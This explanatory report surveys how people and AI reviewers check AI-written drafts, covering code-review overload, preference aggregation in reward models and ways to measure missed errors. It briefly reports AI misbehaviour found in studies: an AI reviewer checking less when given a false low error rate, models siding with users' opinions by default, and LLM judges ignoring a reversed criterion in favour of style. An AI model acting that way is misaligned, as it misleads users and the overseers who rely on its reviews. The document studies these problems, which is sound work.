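V = κ ln(q / q†), with q† = κ / (c − R)

where q is the share of drafts with an error, c the cost of a missed error and R the cost of a repair. The threshold q† is the error rate below which checking doesn't pay, here about 0.85%. It depends on the stakes. If a missed error cost only 30 minutes, the threshold would be 25%, and it would be reasonable to send all 100 drafts unread.

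The model also implies that better AI may not reduce missed errors. If the error rate fell from 10% to 2%, a reviewer who followed the formula would cut her checking from 12.3 minutes to 4.3 and still miss about 0.85 errors per 100 drafts. She would miss fewer only once the error rate dropped below the threshold. To show with 95% confidence that it had, she would have to check about 350 drafts in a row without finding an error.

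Reviewers who trust the drafts too much miss errors, just as rushed reviewers do. Suppose a reviewer believes that 1% of drafts contain an error when 10% do. If she follows the formula, she checks each draft for less than a minute and misses 85% of the errors. She saves 12 minutes of review per draft, but review time plus later damage, measured in minutes, rises by more than 33 per draft.

Something similar may have happened in an earlier experiment that Lijo reanalyses. The researchers gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took an average of 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% reached the right answer. Those who used GPT-4 after a short introduction to prompting took an average of 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% were right. The time saved was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer would take less than about 47 minutes. Lijo notes that the consultants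 may have trusted GPT-4 too much or had little at stake in an experiment.

Under the model's assumptions, a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find the error. That is plausible for a contradiction within the letter, but not for the £84,000, which she can check only against the accounts. A rushed reviewer may skip that check.

Lijo tested some of the predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than on people. It checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures it could look up. With one lookup it caught 32% of the planted errors, with three it caught 48%, and with nine it caught them all. In another test, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling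 the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. These results aren't direct evidence about people, but they matter wherever companies use AI to review the work of other AI.

### Queues of code

Software companies have begun to do this on a large scale, because AI now produces code faster than people can review it. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed.

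They had nearly done so by April 2026. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
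| Approval by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Almost all the additional reviews were therefore silent approvals. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, and the data don't show how long reviewers spent on each one.

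Pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to completion. Reviews seem to have become thinner because of the volume of work, rather than because reviewers particularly trusted AI.

The company's records also showed no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and do not show whether the code has become harder to maintain. The measures could miss a deleted security check, for example. The company was also unusually keen on AI and gave its engineers unlimited access to the tools, so other companies' results may differ.

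Other studies also describe overloaded reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed people who review code. Most reported more pull requests, and 60.7% described low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a problem, including 25.9% who called them a major problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that people wrote fewer review comments per line of code in leading open-source AI projects as the amount of code grew. The rate was far lower still for code from automated accounts.

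According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), overloaded reviewers may approve changes superficially to clear their queue, or leave them waiting without feedback. The delays are frustrating but visible. A superficial approval looks the same in the records as a careful one, so a system that trains on approved code can't distinguish them.

### Forced pauses, highlights and sources

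One remedy is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgment, such as a checklist, a compulsory pause or a request to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Medicine and aviation used such steps long before chatbots existed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. Explanations from the AI worked less well.

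However, people often found the most effective interventions frustrating or cumbersome, so a company that chose its interface by user ratings would probably remove them. The interventions also take time, so a rushed reviewer may learn to tick the boxes without thinking.

Another approach is to direct the reviewer's limited time to the riskiest passages. *SpanUQ* (2026) presents a method that estimates how uncertain a model is about each part of its answer, so that an interface could highlight the doubtful parts. The paper warns that readers may assume someone has checked the rest, though it did not test this with users. The method is also weakest when a model confidently repeats the same false claim each time it answers.

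The effect could depend on how careful the reviewer already was. Suppose the software highlights five of the ten errors in the 100 drafts. The hurried reviewer, who used to catch three, now checks only the highlights and catches five. The careful reviewer, who used to catch eight, would also catch only five if she came to trust the unmarked text.

Showing sources has better evidence behind it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group received the full article, another received the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third received an explanation written by a language model:

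| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as right | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the groups differed greatly in how many wrong answers they caught. Judging from the averages, people caught about 74% with the full article, 81% with the paragraphs and only 40% with the AI explanation. The people given the AI explanation did well overall because they accepted nearly everything and most of the answers were right. They also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the other groups did.

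The researchers told the language model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, so an explanation that gave arguments on both sides might have done less damage. People who saw the paragraphs rejected some correct answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm a claim. People with the full article seemed to do better than those with the paragraphs on answers that summarised or listed several points, though the difference could be due to chance. The participants were members of the public with no deadline, so the study doesn't show how professionals would use the same tools in a hurry.

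In Lijo's terms, putting a source beside the claim lowers κ, the time it takes to find an error. If this halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the reviewer who spends 1.8 minutes on each draft would catch about half of the errors instead of 30%.

Organisations can also check the reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, work on it would stop until they can. Nobody has yet tested these audits at an AI company, but the proposal cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

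The simplest aid for the officer would be to show the relevant line of the accounts next to the appeal's total. She could then catch the £84,000 in a few seconds, even with the printer waiting. This would not help her notice that the letter omits the shelter's closure, because a source can only be shown next to something the letter says.

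## What happens when the reviewer's standard is unclear?

When a reviewer's standard is unclear, their feedback still changes the next draft or the model, but the result may be something nobody wanted. People sometimes give the same text very different ratings, and they often revise their criteria as they read. Seeing drafts can help one reviewer work out what she wants, but it doesn't settle disagreements between several reviewers. Training a model on their pooled judgments settles those disagreements by a rule that none of them chose.

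The charity officer's standard for the donor letter could be unclear in four ways:

- She hasn't formed one. She has never written to donors before, so when the chatbot asks her to rate the opening out of ten, she picks seven. Next week she might pick four.
- She has one but can't state it. She asks for a "warmer" letter, when what bothers her is the word "beneficiaries". The chatbot adds exclamation marks.
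- She changes it while reviewing. She wants the letter to explain how the charity spent every pound, until she reads a draft that does so and finds it tedious.
- Her colleagues have different ones. The director wants a brief letter, and the fundraiser wants the family's story in full.

A good question could uncover the reviewer's dislike of the word "beneficiaries", but if she has no view on an opening, asking her about it would only produce another arbitrary answer.

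### Ratings with no settled opinion behind them

People will often answer a question even if they have no opinion on it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such answers in two datasets of human ratings. In one of them, PRISM, a person gave the same exchange scores of 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. In that exchange, the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot returned the greeting and offered to help.

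The researchers classified 44 cases in which the same person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 of these reflected no real preference, usually because there was so little to judge. In another 14, people seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot from whatever came to mind. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

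The researchers picked these cases because they were inconsistent, so they don't show how common the problem is. The other dataset, PluriHarms, gives a rough idea. People rated how harmful requests were, and when two requests had the same meaning, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. This figure comes from only three pairs of requests, and some raters may have seen a real difference between the wordings.

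The more consistent raters judged requests to be about 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistent ratings did not cancel out. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better model.

A person can also have a stable preference and describe it wrongly. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people believed that urgency made them want help with an email, but their choices depended more on how much effort the email required. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) compared 12 people's descriptions of the screen designs they liked with their choices between pairs of designs. Some who said they preferred minimal designs chose denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier.

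The officer might likewise say she prefers short letters but choose a long one that tells the family's story well. Her edits could reveal this exception, but users who fix only part of what they dislike don't show their whole standard.

### Criteria that change during review

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for a circular problem. Reviewers need criteria to judge outputs, but they work out their criteria by judging them.

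The researchers watched nine people who build products with language models use a tool called EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. GPT-3.5 Turbo had listed the well-known people or organisations in each of 100 tweets. Participants wrote criteria for a good list or accepted the tool's suggestions, and marked lists as good or bad. EvalGen turned the criteria into automatic checks and kept the ones that best matched the participants' marks.

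Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they noticed new kinds of error, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants had required every item on a list to be a proper noun, but after reading more lists they decided it was enough if most items were. One of them also marked lists as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks. A system trained on those marks would learn a standard the reviewer had already dropped.

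The study had only nine participants, all experienced developers. Most worked on a task the researchers supplied, so they may have started without a standard for it. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because new outputs keep raising questions, as new cases do for a court. Their study was too short to test this.

Some later tools are designed to allow for drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which derives scoring rules from examples instead of requiring the reviewer to state them in advance. It looks for what outputs with the same score have in common and how they differ from the others. The rules become more complicated as the material becomes more varied, so the approach is easier to apply to a charity's donor letters than to everything it writes.

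Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested how stable ratings are over a longer period. They had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven research ideas, six from an AI system and one written by a person, and then rate the human idea again about three weeks later. The reliability of the ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be due to chance. The weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities did not change detectably. Despite its title, the study is therefore better evidence that ratings are noisy than that standards move in a particular direction.

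The study also tuned the AI system to the first ratings and had it choose the ideas for the second round. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, but the unchanged human idea's score rose by more. After correcting for that rise, the study found no improvement, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real gain.

### Drafts as a way to discover a standard

Changing one's mind after reading a draft can also be progress. *DimSteer* (2026) draws on the psychologist Paul Slovic's argument that people often form preferences in response to the options they see. The system gives writers controls for different ways a text could vary. An officer who would never have thought to ask for a less deferential letter may realise she wants one when she sees the control.

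*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that AI show a rough draft before doing the full task, so that the user can recognise what she wants and correct the direction early. She might fixate on the first version, so the paper suggests that the AI add comments pointing out alternatives.

The two participants in EvalGen who changed their standard from "every item" to "most items" may have learned that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered it to what the model could manage. Two contrasting drafts would help the officer more than one would, because she could compare them with each other as well as with her first idea. If her standard changes, she should also recheck the letters she has already approved before a system uses them as examples.

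### How often reviewers disagree, and why

Even people with settled standards often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same pairs of chatbot answers. Where at least one reviewer had more than a slight preference, reviewers disagreed about the better answer in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% and 15% of pairs, respectively.

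The researchers then read a sample of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes. These were some of them:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

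Zhang and colleagues conclude that style or an unclear request played a part in more than 75% of reviewers' disagreements. In one pair of answers to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one was 356 words long and the other 53, and neither length is a mistake. Errors mattered less, and caused disagreement when one reviewer missed an error or thought it less serious than another did.

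A pair could have several causes, so the shares overlap. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers rather than asking the reviewers. Some apparent differences of taste may be noise, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that people can disagree with themselves. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges the same difficulty. If two of three reviewers agree, the third may have a different threshold for what is hateful or may have misread the post.

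Reviewers may also understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. The remedy is a clearer question. Asking each reviewer twice would not reveal the difference, because each could use their own meaning both times.

Written principles leave room for disagreement too. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) used 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, to examine two safety datasets in which people chose between pairs of answers. GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair better fit each principle. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs, so reviewers had to decide which mattered more.

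When at least one principle favoured an answer and none conflicted, the reviewers chose the other answer in 28.9% of cases in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that the reviewers misread or ignored the principles. But the researchers took the principles from a separate project, so the reviewers may have been following other instructions. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. Human error is therefore likely to explain only part of the gap between these principles and the reviewers' choices.

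### What averaging does to a disagreement

Suppose that many reviewers compare a brief donor letter with a detailed one, and a share p of them choose the brief one. Training on their choices finds the reward difference at which the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that share:

σ(r(brief) − r(detailed)) = p, so r(brief) − r(detailed) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If half the reviewers want brevity and half want detail, the reward model gives both letters the same score (a difference of ln 1 = 0). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that one comparison per person can't distinguish this split from a group in which nobody cares, because each letter wins half the time in both cases.

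If 60% want brevity, the difference is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The effect on the letters depends on how strongly the language model then trains towards higher rewards. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained model's probabilities are

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(t × r(y))

where π_ref is the original model and t is the strength of the optimisation. If the original model wrote brief and detailed letters equally often, the odds of a brief letter after training are 1.5ᵗ to 1. With t = 1, 60% of letters are brief. With t = 5, the share is 88%, and with t = 10 it is 98%.

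Strong optimisation pleases more people. If 60% of people want brief letters, the rest want longer ones, and the model doesn't know who wants which, then making 60% of letters brief gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of people the kind they want. Strong optimisation makes nearly all letters brief, which raises that to almost 60%, but the 40% who want longer letters almost never get them.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which increases the reward difference. With three reviewers per pair, the brief letter would win about 65% of the majority votes, and the reward difference would rise from 0.41 to 0.61.

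Zhang and colleagues found that small reward differences did not help identify pairs of responses on which people disagreed, although this should work in theory. Standard reward models did slightly worse than guessing at this task, even if they had trained on every reviewer's choice. On MultiPref, an LLM judge also named a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they clearly agreed (73.1%).

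### Why a compromise can win

When there are more than two letters to choose from, the one most reviewers prefer can lose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when a reward model is trained on choices without the reasons for them. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the training data, such as who the reviewer was or which instructions she followed.

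They proved that the learned rewards then rank outputs by their Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting method. An output's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. Suppose 60% of reviewers like a short letter best, then a medium one, then a long one, while the other 40% like the medium letter best, then the long one, then the short one:

| Letter | Against short | Against medium | Against long | Average |
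|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The medium letter gets the highest reward, although 60% of reviewers prefer the short one. Training raises a letter's reward if the letter wins more often than the reward predicts, and lowers it if the letter wins less often, until each letter's predicted average win rate matches its real one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average win rate, so the letter with the highest real average must have the highest reward.

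The result also depends on which letters people compare. Without the long letter, which is nobody's first choice, the short one would win 60% to 40%. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can also change the result, since a chatbot may produce many versions of one answer and few of another.

Reviewers can exploit a Borda count by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the 60% who want the short letter falsely rank the medium one last, the medium letter's average falls to 40% and the short letter wins.

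A compromise may suit the charity well, because every reviewer ranks the medium letter first or second. Halpern and colleagues mention the usual objection that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

The Borda count also ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose leaving out the grants is worth 1 point to each of the 80% who don't need them, and including them is worth 10 points to each of the others. Including them is better by an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per user, but it wins only 20% of comparisons. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from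 comparisons alone.

The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any output any score. Real reward models are more restricted. Halpern and colleagues describe cases where a simple reward model gives the lower score to an answer that every reviewer prefers.

### What fills the gap

If a request leaves the standard open, the model can ask, but it usually guesses. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks with missing or ambiguous information, using several harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools). The agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in only 8.5 to 10.7% with the others. The choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model.

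When a request is unclear, an AI can guess wrong about what the user wants and still produce a report that looks sound. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) removed or blurred details in requests to AI research agents. Leaving out even one important detail often made the reports cover less of what the user needed, especially if that detail set the scope of the question. Missing preferences mattered less. The citations stayed about as accurate as before, so checking them would not reveal the missing coverage.

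When the reviewer's standard is unclear, models often write longer or more polished answers, or agree with the reviewer. Most of the evidence on length is older. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which pooled ratings favoured long answers, but their own data show that individuals differ widely. Naveed and Fain found in tests that a recent model sides with most users' opinions by default.

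Reviewers can favor polished writing over the standard even when the standard is written down. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had a language model grade health advice against a criterion, then reversed the criterion and left the advice unchanged. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed every verdict. The model reversed only 16.8% of its verdicts on advice from one model and 32.2% on advice from another. The test doesn't show what the judge relied on instead, but style is a likely candidate, as in the tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that when language models grade one another without human checks, a preference for fluency over accuracy can grow.

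When the standard is unclear, users often accept what the AI produces. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) points out that a person may reasonably accept an email that is slightly wrong for her if doing so saves enough effort. A system that learns from what she accepts could then wrongly treat its own guess as her preference.

### Rubrics and examples

A written rubric, or list of criteria, makes a standard visible to colleagues and easier to apply consistently. It takes time to write, and criteria drift means someone has to keep revising it. People can also interpret the same criterion differently. All of EvalGen's users wanted a rule against hashtags, but one meant the model should ignore a company mentioned only as "#Nike", and another meant it should list Nike without the symbol. Both got the same check, which looked for the symbol and suited only the second person.

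The more precisely a rubric measures something, the easier it is to overlook that it measures the wrong thing. Suppose the officer wants the letter to fit on one printed page and so sets a 250-word limit. Software can count words perfectly, but a 250-word letter with a large photograph may still run to two pages. The chatbot could also meet the limit by leaving out the appeal's total.

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen, in which a person chooses the criteria, with a fully automatic tool on 100 product descriptions that two of the researchers had graded. The automatic tool wrote nine checks, including one that searched for phrases such as "never order" to detect negative comments, and caught 49% of the bad descriptions. EvalGen caught 73% with four checks. Each tool also rejected 39% of the good descriptions. On summaries of medical conversations, each caught only a third of the bad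 outputs.

Examples of acceptable and unacceptable work can convey things a reviewer can't put into words. They also help her write the rubric. One EvalGen user who had started with criteria said afterwards that everyone should have to look at 20 outputs first. But finding and grading examples takes time, and two letters may differ in so many ways that the reason for preferring one is unclear. The officer could make the reason clearer by pairing a letter she would send with a copy in which only the opening is worse.

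### Asking questions

A clarifying question is useful when the reviewer knows the answer. Suppose a chatbot has a 60% chance of guessing the right length for the letter, and a wrong guess wastes five minutes of the officer's time. Asking her the length would save her two minutes on average, so the question is worthwhile if she can answer it in less than two minutes.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) tested models that asked a simulated user clarifying questions about incomplete software requests, and found that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew. A model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

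Models can also learn when to ask questions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a model that, when given vague instructions, asked a question before answering 85.6% of the time. Across vague and clear instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of cases.

Training or testing with an LLM judge could discourage models from asking clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge gave clarifying questions an average of 6.94 out of 10, compared with 8.48 for answers that covered several possible meanings. If the officer has no view yet, such an answer may be better for her too, because she can choose between two openings more easily than she can say how formal an opening should be.

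### Separate standards for different people

When people want different things, a system could learn a separate profile or model for each person or group. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that pooling people's preferences is especially bad for someone with several unusual tastes, such as in formality, detail and style, because the resulting model matches none of them.

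Separate profiles need more data from each person. They may also have to relearn general lessons, since about half of the user feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined applied to everyone asking the same question. Group models need a way to tell the groups apart. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that this is impossible if the data do not identify users and each user may have made only one comparison. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough under certain conditions.

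A cheaper option is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each output, wider where people are likely to disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such a model on a mixture of choices, some favoring the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then ranked answers by the low end of the range, so that an answer had to do well by both standards. This method ranked a harmful answer above a safe one for 13% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

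Separate profiles don't help when people have to share one result. If the chatbot learned the director's and the fundraiser's tastes separately, it would write two letters, and the charity would still have to decide which to use. The charity could send the brief one to companies and the detailed one to individual donors. If it can print only one, somebody has to have the final say, and the charity has to tell the chatbot whose corrections count.

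## How can one tell whether the feedback is working?

Fewer edits, more acceptances and higher ratings can mean that the drafts have improved or that reviewers are checking less. To tell which, one has to measure how many errors the reviewers catch and test the model on tasks with known answers. AI systems can help find errors that people miss, but they are poor at noticing what a draft leaves out.

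### Why fewer corrections can mean two things

Suppose that 20 of every 100 drafts contain an error and that the reviewer detects 80% of the errors, so she makes 16 corrections. Some months later she makes only eight. Either of two changes could explain it:

| | Drafts with an error | Detection rate | Corrections | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| The drafts got better | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
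| She checked less | 20 | 40% | 8 | 12 |

The number of corrections is the number of errors multiplied by the detection rate, so you can't work out either one from the correction count alone. The last two rows both show eight corrections, but six times as many errors get through in one as in the other. Detection can fall just because a reviewer is busy or has come to trust the drafts, so the last row is realistic.

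### What the usual measures mix together

Edit cost has a further problem, because many edits fix no error. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts of 200 medical notes with the versions that 73 clinicians at a Californian health system finally saved. The AI had written the drafts from recordings of consultations. Eight coders sorted 713 edited passages by what had changed, and a passage could fall into several categories:

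| What the edit changed | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures or orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Name or other personal details | 8.8% |
| Everyday or technical wording | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Politeness or empathy | 3.1% |

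Most edits therefore involved clinical content. Some looked like corrections, such as changing a drug name or replacing a hospital stay with an emergency department visit. Others added detail that a specialist would want. Clinicians also changed "she's doing okay" to "patient reports stable condition", turned paragraphs into bullet lists and moved information to other parts of the note. None of the 11 categories covered reordering, so the percentages don't show how common it was. The researchers also didn't check whether the drafts or the edits were correct, so one can't calculate an error rate even from the apparent corrections.

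*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians at the same institution, which help to explain the edits. Protecting the accuracy of the record was mentioned by 17 clinicians, making notes more professional or quicker to read by 26, and billing or legal reasons by 25. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as protection in case the diagnosis turned out differently. The interviewers showed examples of common edits, which may have prompted some of these answers. Even so, clinicians would clearly still edit notes drafted by a model that made no factual errors.

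How much a draft is edited also depends on who is editing. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report a 2024 pilot in which some physicians changed an average of 1.9% of the words in their drafts and others up to 69.3%. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 notes they rated, but they typically changed about 34% of the words. Family doctors typically changed about 8%, although they found faults in some of their notes. The comparison is rough because there were only three ear, nose and throat specialists, and the ratings and editing figures covered different sets of notes. Physicians left 14.9% of the notes with editing data unedited. Those notes may have been excellent or unread, and Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking their number to detect changes in how carefully physicians review.

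An edit does not prove that the reviewer checked the draft. In the simulation of doctors answering patients' messages, seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35 to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each draft and left the error in.

Acceptance rates depend partly on people's habits. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to involve developers and projects that had accepted more in the past. Suppose one developer accepts 50% of the suggestions they receive, another accepts 20%, and each receives half of the total. The overall rate is 35%. If the first developer later receives 70% of the total, the overall rate rises to 41%, even though the suggestions are no better.

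The share of AI drafts that staff use depends on which drafts are counted. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system that generated a draft reply to every patient message, although 80% of the messages received no response. If staff answer 20 of 100 messages and use the draft for four, they have used 20% of the drafts for messages they answered but only 4% of all the drafts generated.

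A slower measure, which Cursor used in its live comparison, is whether accepted work stays in place. Bad work can also stay in place if nobody notices the fault or nobody is working on that part of the project. *Will It Survive?* (2026), a study of AI agents' code in 215 open-source projects, found that a file's size and recent changes were better predictors of whether the agents' code would change than the code itself was.

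A later change also does not mean that the original was bad. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) estimate that only about one in four changes to accepted code fixes a defect, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code. They also compared the survival of agent and human code in 88 ways, half of them for Devin, an agent that works autonomously. When the analysis treated every line as separate evidence, Devin's code seemed to change sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. But programmers often change many lines at once for a single reason, and when the analysis allowed for this, only three of the 22 comparisons showed Devin's code changing sooner. The result was steadier for agents that developers supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot. Their code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 comparisons and a shorter time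 in only one.

User ratings reflect the quality of the work, how pleasant it was to get, and how much of it the user could judge. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that many clinicians felt less burdened when AI drafted their replies, although measured time savings were inconsistent. Feeling less burdened is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the replies were correct.

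### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure the detection rate is to plant errors in some drafts and count how many the reviewer catches. Someone else keeps a list of the planted errors and removes any the reviewer misses before the drafts go out. If she catches eight of 20 planted errors, her estimated detection rate is 40%. If she also corrected eight real errors, the drafts probably contained about 20 real errors (8 / 0.4), of which she missed about 12.

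Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. Catching eight of them is compatible with a true rate of about 22% to 61%, which would mean between 13 and 37 real errors. Catching 40 of 100 planted errors narrows the range to between 31% and 50%.

The accuracy of the estimate also depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers, but the first errors were so basic that the test could not separate the systems. Harder errors required deleting text as well as altering it. Deletions are difficult to plant because documents often state the same fact more than once. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried to remove every trace of a fact from medical notes, and a panel of AI models accepted only 71 of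 126 attempts. Most of the rejected attempts left the fact in the note in some form or made the note read unnaturally.

Planting too many errors could make reviewers unusually alert. When Lijo truthfully told an AI reviewer that 2% of its drafts contained an error, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of the drafts, and it checked more as the rate rose. People may react similarly, so planted errors should be rare enough not to change what reviewers expect. Some drafts should contain no planted errors, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would seem to detect errors perfectly.

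A reviewer's error rate needs to be measured again when the model changes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an AI judge's error rate on one agent's work does not generally carry over to another's, and recommends auditing random samples. The same is likely true of human reviewers, since someone who reliably caught an old model's obvious mistakes may miss a new model's subtler ones.

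### Comparing two reviewers

Two people who review the same drafts independently can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose the charity officer finds 12 errors in a batch of letters, a colleague finds 10, and six errors are on both lists. The officer found six of her colleague's 10, which suggests that she detects about 60% of errors. The estimated total is therefore 12 / 0.6 = 20. Together they found 16 different errors, so they both missed about four.

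In general, if one reviewer finds a errors, the other finds b, and c are on both lists, then

total ≈ a × b / c

errors missed by both ≈ (a − c)(b − c) / c

Here the total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The two reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about four remain unseen. Researchers developed this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations, and others later proposed it for software inspections (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999, *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*). The mathematician George Pólya applied the reasoning to proofreaders in 1975 (Klazar, 2025, *Cardinalities in proofreading*).

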